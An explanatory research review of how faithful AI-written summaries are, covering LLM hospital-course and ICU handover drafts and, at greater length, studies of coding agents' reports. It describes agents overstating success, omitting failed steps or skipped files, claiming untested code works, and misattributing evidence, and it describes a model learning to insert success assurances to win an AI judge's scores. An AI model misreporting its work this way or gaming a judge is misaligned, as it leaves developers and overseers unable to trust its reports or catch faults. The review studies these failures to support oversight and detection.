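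*The Accuracy and Efficacy of Large Language Model Written Hospital Course Summaries*, a trial planned by Pavol Jozef Safarik University in Slovakia, will randomly assign 786 discharges to a summary written as usual or to a model's draft that a doctor can edit. As the main test of safety, a committee that doesn't know which method produced a summary will judge whether it contains all the important information and nothing false. The model-drafted summaries will pass if the results rule out their meeting this standard at a rate more than 5 percentage points below that of ordinary summaries. The university also plans to assess unedited drafts, which would help show how many problems the doctors fix. The trial's registration lists it as not yet enrolling.

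### Duke's intensive-care handover tool

In the heart and lung surgery intensive care unit at Duke University Hospital, 15 senior physicians take turns caring for patients who may have just had a transplant. They have usually handed patients over by email or in conversation. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Impact Report Volume 26* (2026) describes a tool that collects the unit's daily event logs, assessments and plans at the end of each shift, writes a standard summary for each patient and sends it to the incoming physician. The institute does not name the language model.

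The description of Duke's summaries mentions no step at which the outgoing physician approves them. At Stanford and Pennsylvania, a doctor decides whether to use the draft and is responsible for correcting it. If Duke's summaries go straight to the receiver, there is one fewer chance to catch an error, and the outgoing physician cannot add a concern that isn't in the chart.

The institute reports 8,924 validated outputs, of which 98.4% passed manual checks of factual accuracy. These outputs came from only 97 patient cases, which two critical care physicians assessed on 23 measures in each of four runs (97 × 23 × 4 = 8,924), with two medical students checking their work. The institute doesn't say how many of the 23 measures concerned facts rather than matters such as the order of the text, so the share of summaries with a factual error is unknown. If ten measures were factual and failures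 occurred independently, about 15% of the summaries (1 − 0.984¹⁰) would contain at least one factual error. The share would be smaller if errors clustered in a few difficult cases.

The evaluation does not compare the summaries with physicians' handovers or show what incoming physicians did with them. The institute plans to survey satisfaction and the completeness of handovers before and after deployment. Physicians have disliked receiving the summaries through Microsoft Teams, so the tool's developers are working on other ways to deliver them, including through the hospital's record system. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation has approval for a pilot in surgical intensive care and funding for two related tools, one for nurses' handoffs and one for child psychiatry.

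## What coding agents leave out of their reports

Unlike a doctor correcting a hospital draft, who has usually met the patient, a developer who delegates a task to a coding agent may have seen none of the work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, who talked most about checking an agent's output after it had finished. On long tasks, those who relied on quick scans missed important details. Much of what developers learn about the work therefore depends on what the agent's report contains.

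Two studies from autumn 2026 focused mainly on omissions and measured them in different ways. Xu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, gave agents a fixed set of tasks and tested whether a reader of the reports could answer questions about the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared reports from thousands of real sessions with the logs of what the agents did.

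### From an agent's record to 4,799 questions

Xu and colleagues call their test CTXGAP. Its main sample is 37 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems reported in open-source software projects. The agent ran on HY4-preview, a model with 770 billion parameters that Tencent (2026) released in August. For each task, the agent received the same four instructions: investigate without changing any code, implement a fix, run the tests and report the result, and assess the remaining risk. The researchers measured the agent's report after each instruction, for a total of 148 checkpoints.

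At each checkpoint the test works as follows:

1. HY4-preview reads the full record so far, including the agent's commands, their output and its reasoning, and extracts facts about the task state. It gives each fact a category, such as failure, risk or decision, and an importance level from 1 to 3. Trivial facts (level 1) drop out.
2. The model turns a sample of the remaining facts into questions and writes a reference answer to each.
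3. In fresh sessions, the same model answers every question from the user's instructions and the agent's reports alone, and again from the full record. It makes three attempts each time.
4. In another session, the model grades the answers, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong answer or "unknown".

The model wrote 4,855 questions. The researchers removed 54 that it could not answer even from the full record and two that it could answer from the task description alone, leaving 4,799. Removing questions by score slightly favors the full record, and it widened the gap between the two readings by about half a percentage point.

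Because the questions sample some categories more densely than others, each one has a weight:

w = N ÷ n

Each question has a weight of N/n, where N is the number of eligible facts in a category at one checkpoint and n is the number of questions about them. Suppose a checkpoint has 40 eligible facts about how the code behaves and the model writes 8 questions about them. Each question has a weight of 5 because it represents five facts. The same checkpoint has 12 failures and 6 questions about them, each with a weight of 2. A reader who correctly answers 6 of the 8 questions about behavior and 1 of the 6 about failures has an unweighted score of 7 out of 14, or 50%. The weighted score is (6 × 5 + 1 × 2) ÷ 52, or 62%, which estimates how many of the 52 facts the reader could recover. The weights in the study were usually much smaller. The model extracted 6,887 facts, so the average weight was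 at most about 1.4.

### About half the answers were in the reports

| What the reader had | Mean length in characters | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latest report only | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| All reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Everything on the terminal display | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| Full record without the agent's reasoning | 107,388 | 89.0% |
| Full record | 167,389 | 92.7% |

All the reports together fall 40.7 points short of the full record (95% confidence interval 37.3 to 43.8). The terminal display closes about half of that gap, but a developer would have to scroll back through four times as much text, and the study does not show how much of it people read. The first row, where a developer comes back to a finished task and reads only the last message, may be closer to what people usually do. That developer would have less than a quarter of the answers.

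The gap also appeared when the agent succeeded. The benchmark's hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed 30 of the 37 problems by the end. On questions about the final state of those 30 tasks, the reports scored 57.1% and the full record 91.9%. The full record scored higher on 28 of the 30 tasks.

Facts that an agent left out of one report seldom appeared in a later one. The average number of missing facts rose from 9.4 at the first checkpoint to 22.3 at the last, and 18.9 of those dated from earlier steps. Some no longer mattered by then. For example, a test that failed in the second step may have passed in the third.

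### The agent could answer when asked

Xu and colleagues also copied the agent's session at each checkpoint and asked the copy the questions. The copy scored 93.6%, slightly higher than a fresh reader given the full record. The agent could therefore have supplied nearly everything missing from its reports if asked.

But the questions came from the record, and some of them reveal what a supervisor would need to find out. One question was why the risk of a server error for certain websites was more extensive than the agent had first believed, which only someone who already knew about the risk could ask. The 93.6% therefore shows how well an agent answers a person who knows exactly what to ask.

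Agents disclosed much less in response to general requests. Adding a model-written progress summary to the reports raised the score only from 52.0% to 52.8%, while a summary with fixed headings raised it to 59.7%. The last instruction in every task was also a general request, to assess the remaining risk, and the 34.8-point gap remained after the agent had responded to it.

Asking also works only while the session still exists with its history intact. A developer who takes over from a colleague may have only the reports.

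### A compatibility risk that never reached the reports

The question about server errors comes from a task on Django, a widely used framework for building websites. Django checks on each request that a user's login is still valid, and the new code made that check sometimes call a new method. Most sites inherit the method from Django, but a site that defines its own kind of user account may not have it, and the call would crash on that site.

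The agent worked out that this could happen more often than it had first thought. One trigger was a change to the site's secret key, and the other, much more ordinary, was a password change. If somebody changes a password on a laptop and then opens the site on a phone, Django should log the phone out, but an affected site would return a server error. The agent's reports did not convey that condition. The reader with the reports failed all three attempts at the question, while the reader with the full record answered correctly every time.

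A developer deciding whether to accept this fix would want to know about the error. In a second case, from a task on the testing tool pytest, it is less clear that anyone needed the missing fact. To compare test results with and without its changes, the agent backed up its files and restored the original versions. A shell error then stopped the script before any test ran. The agent restored its changes from the backup and repeated the comparison successfully. Its reports gave the final results but didn't mention the failed first attempt.

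A cautious supervisor might want to know that the agent's changes had briefly existed only in a backup, but the result was sound. HY4-preview gave both facts the highest importance level. Xu and colleagues point out that the Django case does not show a supervisor making a wrong decision, and neither does the pytest case.

### Mentioning a fact is not conveying it

In another Django task, the agent reported using a fake version of psql, a command-line program for databases, in an end-to-end test, but did not explain how the test worked. The record shows that the agent had written two scripts. One stood in for psql and printed the settings it received, and the other ran Django's connection code with and without a password. The reader with the reports failed three times when asked to name the scripts and explain what each did.

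To find out how common this was, two people independently examined 195 facts that readers had failed to recover from the reports. The percentages below are weighted to represent all the unrecovered information:

| What the report contained | Annotator A | Annotator B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A mention without enough detail | 55.4% | 59.2% |
| No mention | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| Enough detail, but the reader missed it | 2.5% | 3.7% |
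| Uncertain | 0% | 3.4% |

For both annotators, the largest group was events mentioned without enough detail, although the confidence intervals are too wide to establish that this group was a majority. Ward staff have the same problem when they read only "CT abdomen pending" in a handoff note. A checker that tests only whether a report mentions each important event would pass many reports that lack the detail needed to make a decision.

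The researchers then tried to repair 99 of these cases. Adding another bare mention had no detectable effect on the score (−0.2 points, confidence interval −2.7 to +2.5). Adding evidence from the record raised the score by 18.9 points compared with adding the bare mention. Part of that gain comes from how the researchers chose the evidence, since they could see the reference answer when they did so. In 11 cases, the evidence contained at least half of the answer's wording. Without those cases, the gain was 13.8 points.

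The reports already mentioned all 99 facts, so adding a bare mention could add little. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when a report mentions something for the first time. For the server error, one line such as "some sites may show errors after a password change" would probably have failed CTXGAP's question about the cause. But the developer would have known there was something to ask about, and the agent could probably have explained the rest.

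### More information at the same length

Some of the gap could arise because a short report has to leave things out. To test this, Xu and colleagues compared the original reports at 129 checkpoints with model-written versions of about the same total length. A plain rewrite raised the share of information a reader could recover by 8.3 points. A targeted rewrite, meant to favor the kinds of information that reports tend to omit, raised it by 8.5 points. Targeting therefore had no detectable benefit over a plain rewrite (a difference of 0.2 points, with a confidence interval of −1.5 to +1.8).

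The original reports therefore used some of their space poorly. But the comparison favors the rewrites, which replaced a series of reports with text written from the full record up to that point. The agent wrote its reports one step at a time and could not shorten an early one when a later discovery turned out to matter more. The researchers treat the 8-point gain as evidence of what a report of that length could hold, and do not claim that an agent would achieve the same gain on its own.

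Targeting did help somewhat when the researchers kept the original reports and added a summary at the end. Targeted summaries scored 2.4 points higher than general ones of similar length. Much of a general summary probably repeats the reports above it.

Larger gains required longer summaries. In a related test that counted only omitted facts a reader could not have inferred, general summaries recovered 3.1% of them and targeted summaries recovered 60.2%. The targeted summaries had a median length of about 5,700 characters, compared with 1,600 for the general ones. When held to the same length limit as the general summaries, the targeted ones recovered 11.0%.

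### Omissions that matter to a supervisor

One objection to CTXGAP is that summaries are supposed to omit things. The gap is a problem only if it includes facts a supervisor needs.

Xu and colleagues used HY4-preview and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to judge whether the facts behind 200 questions would help a supervisor decide what to do next or assess progress and risk. Neither model was given the readers' scores. On the 125 scored questions that both models judged relevant, readers scored 55.3% with the reports and 91.4% with the full record, a gap of 36.1 points. The gap was 35.3 points on all the scored questions that HY4-preview judged relevant and 36.4 points on all those that the DeepSeek model judged relevant.

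This answers the objection only in part, because the models labeled so many questions relevant. HY4-preview labeled 151 of 193 relevant (78%), and DeepSeek's model labeled 135 of 184 (73%). A report detailed enough to answer three-quarters of such questions would be very long. No human judged relevance in this part of the study. Human developers might have chosen a much smaller set, and agents' reports might cover that set better or worse.

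The researchers also had a model play the supervisor and write the agent's next instruction. The instruction changed in 71.8% of cases when they gave the model a fact missing from the reports, and in 52.5% when they gave it a fact it could already have found there. The difference suggests that missing facts have some influence, but only one of the seven changed instructions the researchers inspected explicitly dealt with the new fact.

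In a more practical test, *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of 882 known problems OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found when reviewing 339 code changes that agents had made. Given the changes and the rest of the project's code, the model found 23.0% on average. Adding the agent's full log raised this to 25.9%, with an improvement in four of the six combinations of agent and review software. Four ways of selecting or organizing the log did better, at 27.1% to 30.4%.

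In one case, the log contained an agent's assumption that its new code would respect developers' custom rules for converting data. That gave the reviewer something specific to test, and the new code turned out to ignore the rules.

Details from the log can help a reviewer find faults, but the average benefit was modest, and selected details worked better than the whole log. A model identified the "known problems" by comparing each change with a reference solution, so a human reviewer might not have considered all of them worth raising.

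Agents sometimes fail to mention that they skipped files, which is hard to defend as good summarizing. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent models by asking them to review sets of files and explain what their review had covered. In 774 reviews, the agent did not open every file. In 213 of those (27.5%), it neither disclosed the gap nor falsely claimed a complete review. The rate varied from none of 61 incomplete reviews for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 54 of 82 for xAI's Grok-4.6, so brevity does not make the silence unavoidable.

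### One model did the work and marked the test

HY4-preview carried out the tasks in CTXGAP, chose the facts, wrote the questions and reference answers, answered the questions and did most of the grading. If it has an odd idea of what counts as a fact worth knowing, that idea affects every stage. Xu and colleagues ran several checks on this:

- They rebuilt the whole test with a DeepSeek model, which chose its own facts and questions from the same 37 records. It found a gap of 39.8 points, close to the original 40.7.
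- Two people graded the answers to 360 questions without knowing which material the reader had used. The gap was 40.5 points by their grades and 41.0 by the model's.
- On 74 questions that two models agreed did not depend on an exact file name, command or other literal detail, the gap was still 36.9 points.

Literal details may widen the gap, but they do not account for most of it.

The study covers few agents. HY4-preview produced gaps of 39 to 49 points in three agent programs, and an agent running on DeepSeek-v4-flash had a gap of 52.7 points on 12 tasks. Xu and colleagues did not test agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The preview is also out of date, since Tencent (2026) launched the finished Hy4 on November 4.

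The researchers used the 37 of their 76 tasks that were ready for analysis, so the sample was not random either. Only 10.8% of the 37 were in the hardest group, compared with 25.0% of all 76. The gap on the other 39 tasks was 46.2 points, so the main figure may be somewhat low for the full set.

CTXGAP involved no human supervisors. Its reader had only the instructions and the reports, so the 40.7 points measure what is missing from the reports. A real developer may know the project well, and can open the changed files, run the program or ask the agent a question. A developer who looks at the code as well as the reports will miss less.

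### One action in eleven in real sessions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined 5,851 sessions in which developers used agents on their own projects. The sessions come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection from developers who installed a tool for logging their agents' work and agreed to share the logs. About 83% of the sessions used Anthropic's Claude Code. Baumann and colleagues warn that these developers are early adopters working on public code, and that sessions in which a developer threw away all of the agent's work may be missing.

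For each session, a language model split the agent's final message into separate claims. The researchers then matched each claim to at most one action in the log, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command. They used fixed rules where possible and a model for the rest. Their measure of omission is:

Omission = 1 − (actions that the report refers to ÷ all actions in the log)

Across the 5,115 sessions with usable data, reports left out an average of 90.6% of the agent's actions, mentioning about one in eleven.

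That number makes the reports look worse than they are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Since a claim can match only one action, a report with four claims about 59 actions can refer to at most 7% of them. "Updated all six handlers" counts as a reference to only one edit. Many actions are also not worth reporting. For example, an agent may open 20 files to find the one it needs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report has to be shorter than a log, but their measure gives opening the wrong file the same weight as deleting a database.

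The study also compares the log of a whole session with only its last message. In a later, larger release of SWE-chat, almost 18,000 sessions contain more than 229,000 user prompts, or about 13 per session. If a developer makes ten requests in a row, the final message may describe only the tenth, because the agent has already reported on the others. Results from CTXGAP suggest that these earlier reports matter, since its reader scored 23.9% with the latest report and 52.0% with all of them. The one-in-eleven figure covers only the final message, so it may understate the share of the work that the developer heard about.

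A second measure tested how much of the log a reader could reconstruct. A small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the final message alone and listed the types of action it implied. The researchers compared this list with the log using an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × matching actions ÷ (actions listed + actions in the log)

The average F1 score was 0.202, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. Length limits this score too. A reader who correctly lists six actions from a session of 59 scores only 12 ÷ 65, or 0.18. But the measure is lenient about detail, because the reader only has to name the type of action. "Edited a file" counts as a match even if the reader has no idea which file.

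The same limits apply to all the sessions, so comparing them is more informative than either average. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A developer therefore can't judge whether the work is sound by how much the report includes.

### Testing whether reports drift toward the plan

Agents often announce what they are going to do, and then do something else because the code turns out to be different from what they expected. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to know whether the final report then describes the work as it happened or as the agent had planned it. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of six action types and calculated two quantities:

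Departure = 1 − (longest sequence shared by plan and log ÷ length of plan)

Drift = (longest sequence shared by report and plan − longest sequence shared by report and log) ÷ length of report

A shared sequence is a list of action types that occur in the same order in both, though other actions may come between them. Positive drift means the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the work.

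Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. Instead, it reads the file twice, edits it and reads it again. It reports, "I updated the file and ran the tests." The plan and the log share two steps, read and edit, so departure is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The report shares both of its steps with the plan but only the edit with the log, so drift is (2 − 1) ÷ 2, or +0.5.

In the real sessions, agents left an average of 27.7% of their planned steps undone. Among the 2,327 sessions that had a plan, a log and a report, median drift (how much more the report resembled the plan than the work) was zero, and drift was positive in 38.7%, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But drift rose as agents departed further from their plans (correlation 0.55), with an estimated increase of 0.77 between no departure and complete departure. Adjusting for the lengths of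 the plan, log and report barely changed this. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports follow the work when the agent keeps to its plan, but shift toward the plan when the agent departs from it.

Some of that pattern follows from the definitions. If departure is zero, the log contains the entire plan in order, so any sequence that the report shares with the plan is also in the log. Drift then cannot be positive, whatever the agent wrote. Departure and drift would therefore probably be correlated even if agents ignored their plans when writing reports.

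The researchers could have estimated this effect by swapping reports between sessions and measuring the correlation again, but they describe no such comparison. The evidence that agents narrate abandoned plans is therefore suggestive at best. If agents do this, they may be reusing the plan as an outline for the report rather than trying to mislead.

### The check on claims that failed

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked two of the model's tasks by hand. The first was extracting steps from agents' plans. For 50 passages, the model listed 171 steps, 33 of which were not in the text. It missed no steps in 41 of the passages. Its F1 score was 0.81, above the passing mark of 0.75 the researchers had set in advance.

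The model did badly at its other job, deciding whether the log supported a claim when the fixed rules could not decide. It agreed with the human coder on only 56% of 99 claims, and Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.19. The model accepted 67% of the claims, while the human accepted 36%.

The same model helped match claims to actions for the omission measure. Its leniency should make omission look lower than it is, so it does not explain the high average. But the researchers do not report checking by hand how well the model split reports into claims, a step that both the omission and drift measures depend on.

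The failure matters most for the study's estimate that 35.3% of agents' claims lacked support in the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich publish the figure but draw no conclusion from it. They regard it as a lower bound because the model accepted claims too readily, and the data cannot show how much higher the true share is.

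## False claims in coding agents' reports

A developer who notices a gap in a report can ask about it, but a confident false statement gives them no reason to ask. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had no reliable count of such statements. Yang and colleagues, at Peking University and Microsoft, had people check agents' claims instead of relying on a language model. Their November 2026 study also uses sessions from SWE-chat.

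### Two samples for two questions

The first sample shows what kinds of false claims agents make. It builds on *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 episodes labelled "inaccurate self-reporting" and kept those in which the agent, once challenged, admitted or corrected the fault, which left 395 claims. The logs showed what was wrong with 339 of them, and the other 56 were unresolved.

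To measure how often false claims occur, the researchers drew a second sample of 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could, which gave them 435 usable work reports. One author compared each report with the conversation and log up to that point, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in each of 162 reports (37.24%).

The first sample can't show how often agents make false claims, since every claim in it was already known to be faulty. It also overrepresents errors that users can notice. A developer sees at once that a button doesn't work, but may never learn that an agent gave the wrong reason for last week's crash.

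### Real work and false conclusions

| What was wrong with the claim | Claims | Share of 339 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It overstated the success of the task | 235 | 69.3% |
| It misreported an observation | 45 | 13.3% |
| It gave a faulty technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% |
| It attributed evidence to the wrong thing | 28 | 8.3% |

Some claims fall into more than one category. Two authors classified the claims independently and agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.76 across the 11 subtypes.

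An agent's report that a pull request was "Done" belongs to the largest category. The agent had completed the merge and the tests had passed, but it had uploaded the changes to the wrong repository, so the developer's pull request still wasn't updated.

An agent can misreport an observation by reading too much into a program's output. One agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and formatting, and kept only the output line showing that 236 files had been checked and no fixes applied. The agent then reported "All clean." Biome can print that no fixes were applied even when it has found problems, and a later check found a formatting error.

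One agent uploaded a fix and told the user that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but it had misattributed a passing health check to the new version. The check had tested the old version, which was still running, and the new one had not started. If the fix had been meant to close a security hole, the developer would have wrongly believed that the hole was closed.

A coding agent gave a faulty explanation for why an app played no sound. A helper agent had suggested that one audio component might not be receiving a signal. In its final report, the coding agent stated as fact that the component produced a stream with no audio in it, though nothing it had observed singled out that component. The coding agent wrote a replacement that compiled, but compiling didn't show that the app would play sound.

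Most of the claims that overstated success did so in one of three ways:

- **Part of the job was missing (110 claims).** An agent changed a form to use a dropdown menu and reported that all changes were in place. The same page had a second set of controls, which still used plain text boxes.
- **The change did not work under a condition the agent had promised to cover (71 claims).** An agent raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page itself still asked for 100 results, which overrode the new limit.
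- **The agent treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result (56 claims).** An agent added code to create missing database tables and assured the user that the tables would now exist. The routine it relied on discarded every block of database commands, because each block began with a comment. The user restarted the server and got the same errors.

Passing tests only partly protect against such claims, because each test covers only particular inputs and a particular version of the code. In another database task, new, rebuilt and recovered tables all had to have the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported every task complete. But for tables that already had a certain kind of key, the code stopped before restoring the indexes, and neither test covered such tables. Someone skimming the report would have seen real edits and passing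 tests, which are normally good reasons to believe the rest.

### What it took to put things right

Yang and colleagues traced what happened after the user's challenge in 286 cases from the first sample:

| | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Further user turns | 4.3 | 3 | 9 |
| Commands and other tool calls | 35 | 19 | 86 |
| Recorded minutes | 12.7 | 5.6 | 32.3 |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of cases took much longer than the rest. In the pull-request case, the agent first uploaded its work under a different branch name, which changed nothing. It then found the contributor's separate copy, uploaded the work there and confirmed that the conflicts were gone. In a simpler case, an agent added four to-do files to an existing six and reported a total of 14. Recounting was quick, but the wrong number was also in the project's status file,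 so the agent had to correct the file and deliver it again.

The recorded minutes cover the time the agent spent responding and running commands. They leave out the gaps before each user message, when the developer may have been testing the program, puzzling over the result or typing a complaint. In that respect they understate the time lost to the false claim. But they also include work the agent would have had to do anyway, such as updating the right copy of the pull request.

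A language model also labeled 40.3% of the developers' messages in these exchanges as dissatisfied, compared with 17.9% of messages from other sessions. Excluding the first objections, the figure was still 30.7%. Some of that dissatisfaction was surely about software that still didn't work, and would have been there even if the agent had reported the failure honestly.

These problems arise only from false claims that a user caught. An unchallenged false claim causes no problems at first, but it may cause worse ones later, when other work depends on it.

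### How to read the figure of 37%

Of the 162 affected reports in the second sample, 62 had one unfaithful claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. Allowing only for sampling error, the true share of affected reports for sessions like these is between about 33% and 42%.

The definition of an unfaithful claim is broad, covering any claim that goes beyond what the record supports, even if it later turns out to be true. The annotators did not mark a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test, but they did mark assurances that went further than the evidence. They also gave a wrong file count the same weight as a false statement about a live service. The 37% therefore includes reports with only minor errors, and the study did not estimate what share of reports would have led a developer into a serious mistake.

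Other features of the method could make the figure too high or too low. The second author checked the first author's labels instead of labeling the reports independently, so it is unknown how often two people would have agreed. When the researchers could not settle a claim from the log, they left it unresolved but kept the report in the total, which may make the share too low.

SWE-chat's bias toward early adopters also applies here, and its range of models is narrow. In the version Tang and colleagues used, which covers January to April 2026, Anthropic's Claude models wrote 94.9% of the responses with a recorded model. The 37% figure therefore probably describes Claude models from early 2026 or before, and Anthropic has since released stronger ones.

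### A detector that checks each claim

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare a report with the agent's log. Guided by the four categories, it checks each claim in the report and gives a verdict, the relevant evidence and a reason. Its input covers only what happened before the report, so it can't base a verdict on a user's later complaint.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from the second sample whose status the annotators had been able to determine. The published percentages are enough to work out the underlying counts:

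| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfaithful claims found, out of 484 | 421 (87%) | 289 (60%) |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| False alarms, out of 1,872 faithful claims | 42 | 78 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 91% | 79% |

About one claim in five was unfaithful. Because a report usually makes several claims, more than a third of reports contained at least one unfaithful claim.

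FaithDetector found more of the errors than the plain request did and raised fewer false alarms. In one report, an agent said a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the code had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught this error and the plain request did not. But FaithDetector could be too strict. It flagged a claim that installing a package had created a certain file, because the agent had never checked that the file existed. The annotators accepted the claim because the installation normally creates that file.

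The comparison does not show that the categories caused the gap. A model asked only a general question may stop after finding one or two problems, and an instruction to check every claim might have closed much of the gap. The scores also leave out claims that the annotators could not settle, which are likely to be the hardest for a detector too. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is.

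### No contradicted admissions of failure

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), published a month earlier, examined reports on much harder work. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had to build or improve AI agents to meet a customer's written requirements. The results were mostly poor. When building a new agent from scratch, the best model averaged only 19 points out of 100 on cases it had not seen.

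The researchers compared the final reports from two groups of tasks with what the models had done and the feedback they had received:

| Final reports | Total | Contradicted by the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asserted completion | 40 | 9 |
| Admitted partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

If the reports were independent, a split this uneven would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, but the same five models wrote all of them, so they were not fully independent. Finding no contradictions in 21 reports is also compatible with a true contradiction rate of about 13%. Still, the direction is what one would expect, because an agent that says the job is unfinished makes a weaker claim, which leaves less for the record to contradict.

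Wang and colleagues found an overall rate of false reports of 9 in 61, or about 15%, well below the 37% in Yang and colleagues' sample. They used a narrower standard, counting a report as false only if the record contradicted it, not if the record merely failed to support it. They did not count an agent as misreporting if it accurately described its own tests but performed badly on unseen cases.

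In four of the six contradicted reports on newly built agents, the model claimed that its code worked though it had never run the final version. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output for both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. In another task, GPT-5.5 described improvements from a later version of its work but delivered an earlier version without them.

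Some of the agents that the models built had the same fault. In a third group of tasks, models added features to existing agents, and 33 attempts produced an agent that Wang and colleagues could run. Thirteen of these agents reported, in at least one test case, an outcome that their own records contradicted. One of them, which had to keep a project's documentation up to date, declared its work complete although four of the five required types of output were empty.

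### A growing share of a shrinking total

Tang and colleagues analyzed 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, some from SWE-chat and the rest from developers who had published their chat histories. GPT-5.4 identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. Two people checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine. Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.6% of the episodes, making it the third most common problem, after ignoring a developer's explicit constraints and misreading what the developer wanted.

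In one episode, a developer asked an agent to verify, item by item, that a task was finished and the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error because the database lacked the necessary column.

The 22.6% is a share of the problems that developers complained about, so it doesn't measure how often reports were false. It also isn't an independent check on Yang and colleagues' first sample, which came from the same episodes. Both leave out false claims that nobody noticed.

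Between February 2025 and April 2026, inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of these problems, while problems of all kinds became less frequent per user message. False reports could therefore have become less frequent even as their share grew. For example, if developers' objections fell from 100 to 60 per 1,000 messages, and objections to false reports fell from 20 to 15, the share concerning false reports would rise from 20% to 25%. Tang and colleagues don't say whether the number of false reports rose or fell.

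Even the growth in share may partly reflect a shift toward using agents from the command line. Inaccurate reports accounted for 26.7% of problems in command-line sessions and 20.4% in code editor sessions. Most of the command-line sessions came late in the period, which would raise the overall share even if the share within each setting had stayed the same. Within each setting, the share rose by too little to rule out chance. The data therefore support the modest conclusion that coding errors became a smaller part of developers' complaints and false reports did not shrink as quickly.

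### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, has a direct measurement over several generations of models. A system card is a document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. Anthropic used an automated classifier to search training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. On a set of training tasks that the models had in common, the rates were:

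| Model | Episodes flagged |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46% |
| More recent models | 0.16% to 0.30% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.18% |

These rates are far below 37%, but they measure something much narrower. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so it probably misses many of the overstatements Yang and colleagues counted. Training tasks also differ from real projects, where an agent may have to deliver its work to a particular repository or server. The figures are more useful for comparing models, and they suggest the most blatant misreporting fell by about two-thirds between Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1.

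Anthropic also had one model probe another in about 4,100 simulated sessions and a third score the results. One score covered false claims that a task was complete, successful or verified, and Mythos 5.1 did better on it than earlier models. Many of the scenarios were deliberately unusual, so the scores don't show how often models make such claims in ordinary use.

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes an earlier test of progress summaries. Anthropic gave each model a record of coding work with obvious signs of failure, such as failing tests or missing features, and asked for a summary. Some requests were neutral, and others began with praise for a job well done. A summary counted as dishonest if it did not mention the failures.

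In Anthropic's test, earlier Claude models wrote dishonest summaries more than half the time. Mythos 5 did so much less often, though slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had picked records in which a model in training had already misled the user, to tempt the tested models into dishonesty, so the earlier models' high rate is not typical of everyday use. The records were also shorter than those in which Anthropic had seen similar failures in real use.

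Mythos 5 still made such mistakes at Anthropic. The June document describes how it once reported a production release as healthy without checking it well enough, and another time claimed to have tested work end to end when it had not.

### Does training reward confident completion?

Tang and colleagues suggest why false reports might persist while code improves. Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Tests can score code automatically, but a report's honesty is much harder to score, so training may improve the code without making the report more honest. If the score also depends on a judge who reads the report, a confident "everything works" may even score higher than a careful account of what is still uncertain.

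Yang and colleagues cite a similar case involving Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what a computer will show after an agent acts. During training, it learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. But they also cite an experiment in which persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4.

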